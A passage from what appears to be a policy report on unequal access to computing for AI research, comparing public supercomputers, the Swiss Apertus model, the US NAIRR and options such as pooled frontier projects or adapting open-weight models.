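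Chen and colleagues found only a weak link between the chips a paper used and its influence. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90% of the reported computing capability but received only 27 to 32% of citations. Ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. This is good news for researchers with small budgets, but it doesn't show that they could study everything they wanted, because papers only report experiments that somebody could afford to run. The analysis also left out more than 60% of the papers because they did not give enough detail.

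Access is uneven within academia too. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that four institutions held about 74% of the country's institutional GPU capacity. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities in the United States used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023.

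### Public machines

Governments have built shared computers partly to close this gap. The table below compares machines already in use with one of the European Union's planned "gigafactories", and shows how long each would take to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The times assume 40% utilisation and uninterrupted use of the whole machine. The existing machines have chips about as fast as an H100. The gigafactory row assumes Blackwell chips.

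| Machine | AI chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany, part of the EuroHPC network | About 24,000 | 20 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,000 | 4 years |
| Isambard-AI, part of the UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 | 7 years |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | 2 months |

JUPITER also supports one of EuroHPC's AI factories, which give researchers and start-ups computing time and technical help. The planned gigafactories would be much larger. Woodward and Rogoyski say the EU wants four or five, as part of a programme meant to attract €200 billion of investment. Even so, each gigafactory would have less than a fifth of the 550,000 accelerators that Woodward and Rogoyski count at SpaceX's Colossus 2.

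A gigafactory could also be out of date for frontier training by the time it opens. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year from Grok 4, the largest run at the start of 2028 would use 32 times as much as Grok 4 did. A gigafactory with Blackwell chips would need about five years to complete that run. Newer chips would shorten the time, but private laboratories would have them too.

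The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is harder to compare because it gives researchers time on many systems, some of it donated by companies. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. If that money were all spent renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would buy about 13 million chip-hours, less than 4% of what a training run the size of Grok 4's needs.

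NAIRR was meant to support many projects rather than train one frontier model. Such sharing is the main reason a public machine's total size is a poor guide to what any one team can train. Even Alps would provide only about 11 chips per team if 900 teams shared it equally.

### Apertus, a model trained on a public machine

Switzerland gave one project a much larger share. In September 2025, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on Alps. They published its weights, code and the details needed to rebuild its training data. The larger of the two versions has 70 billion parameters, all of which work on every token, and learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages:

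6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run took about 6 million chip-hours, or two months at its full size of 4,096 chips. At $2.74 per chip-hour, renting that capacity would have cost about $16 million. The chips averaged roughly 30% of their peak speed. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on all of Alps would take more than five years, not four.

In its developers' tests of general language understanding, Apertus did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was then a year old. It was well behind the best open-weight models at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-V3 was much stronger, even though it came out nine months earlier and used about half as much training compute.

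Some of that difference came from the Swiss team's deliberate choices. The team left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, devoted an unusually large share of the training to languages other than English, and used a dense design, which needs more compute than a mixture of experts. The comparison suggests that another 4,000 chips would not have been enough to make Apertus competitive with the best models. Its developers did produce a large model whose training other researchers can inspect in full, which private laboratories rarely offer.

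### Pooled frontier projects and cheaper alternatives

Belfield argues that governments should pool their resources to train frontier models through a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, expand if the pilot worked and eventually absorb the members' other frontier projects. Access to advanced chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. He thinks a joint project could be more legitimate and secure than one run by a technology company or a single government, and would be less prone to misuse.

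Even if larger training runs keep producing better models, a developer whose final runs match Grok 4's could spend $5 billion to $12 billion on research compute alone. By the time a new organisation had hired staff and obtained chips, the leading developers would probably have advanced further.

Woodward and Rogoyski think a country without a frontier developer would get better value from several smaller projects. Their cost estimates are rough orders of magnitude.

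| Public aim | Approach | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep essential services running if a foreign supplier withdraws its model | Run open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Support national languages and specialist fields | Adapt open-weight models | Less than $10 million per model |
| Judge which models are safe and useful | Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

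The first option looks affordable with Large 4. Lautier reports that a compressed version needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. At Nebius's list price, running four B200s all year costs about $300,000. A busy service would need many more, but a government could start with four and add chips as use grew.

An older open-weight model can summarise hospital records or sort through security alerts, but defenders may need the strongest models to find software flaws before attackers do. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore also want guaranteed access to frontier models, though such a guarantee could be hard to trust. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. International users of the more widely available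 model did not get it back until 1 July.

The strongest argument for a pooled project outside the United States is that the American government could cut off access to American models in a crisis. European governments built the Galileo satellite system because Washington, though an ally, could do the same with GPS. But a European frontier model would still depend on imported chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite one count in which about 70% of national AI projects already have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

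Besiroglu and colleagues propose using public computing instead for work that companies have less reason to fund, such as understanding how large models reach their answers, testing their safety and building models for neglected diseases. Some of this work requires large clusters, but much of it can start from an existing model. A public programme could study Large 4 or Apertus now and use its chips for experiments instead of a new training run. It would need access from developers to study the strongest closed models.
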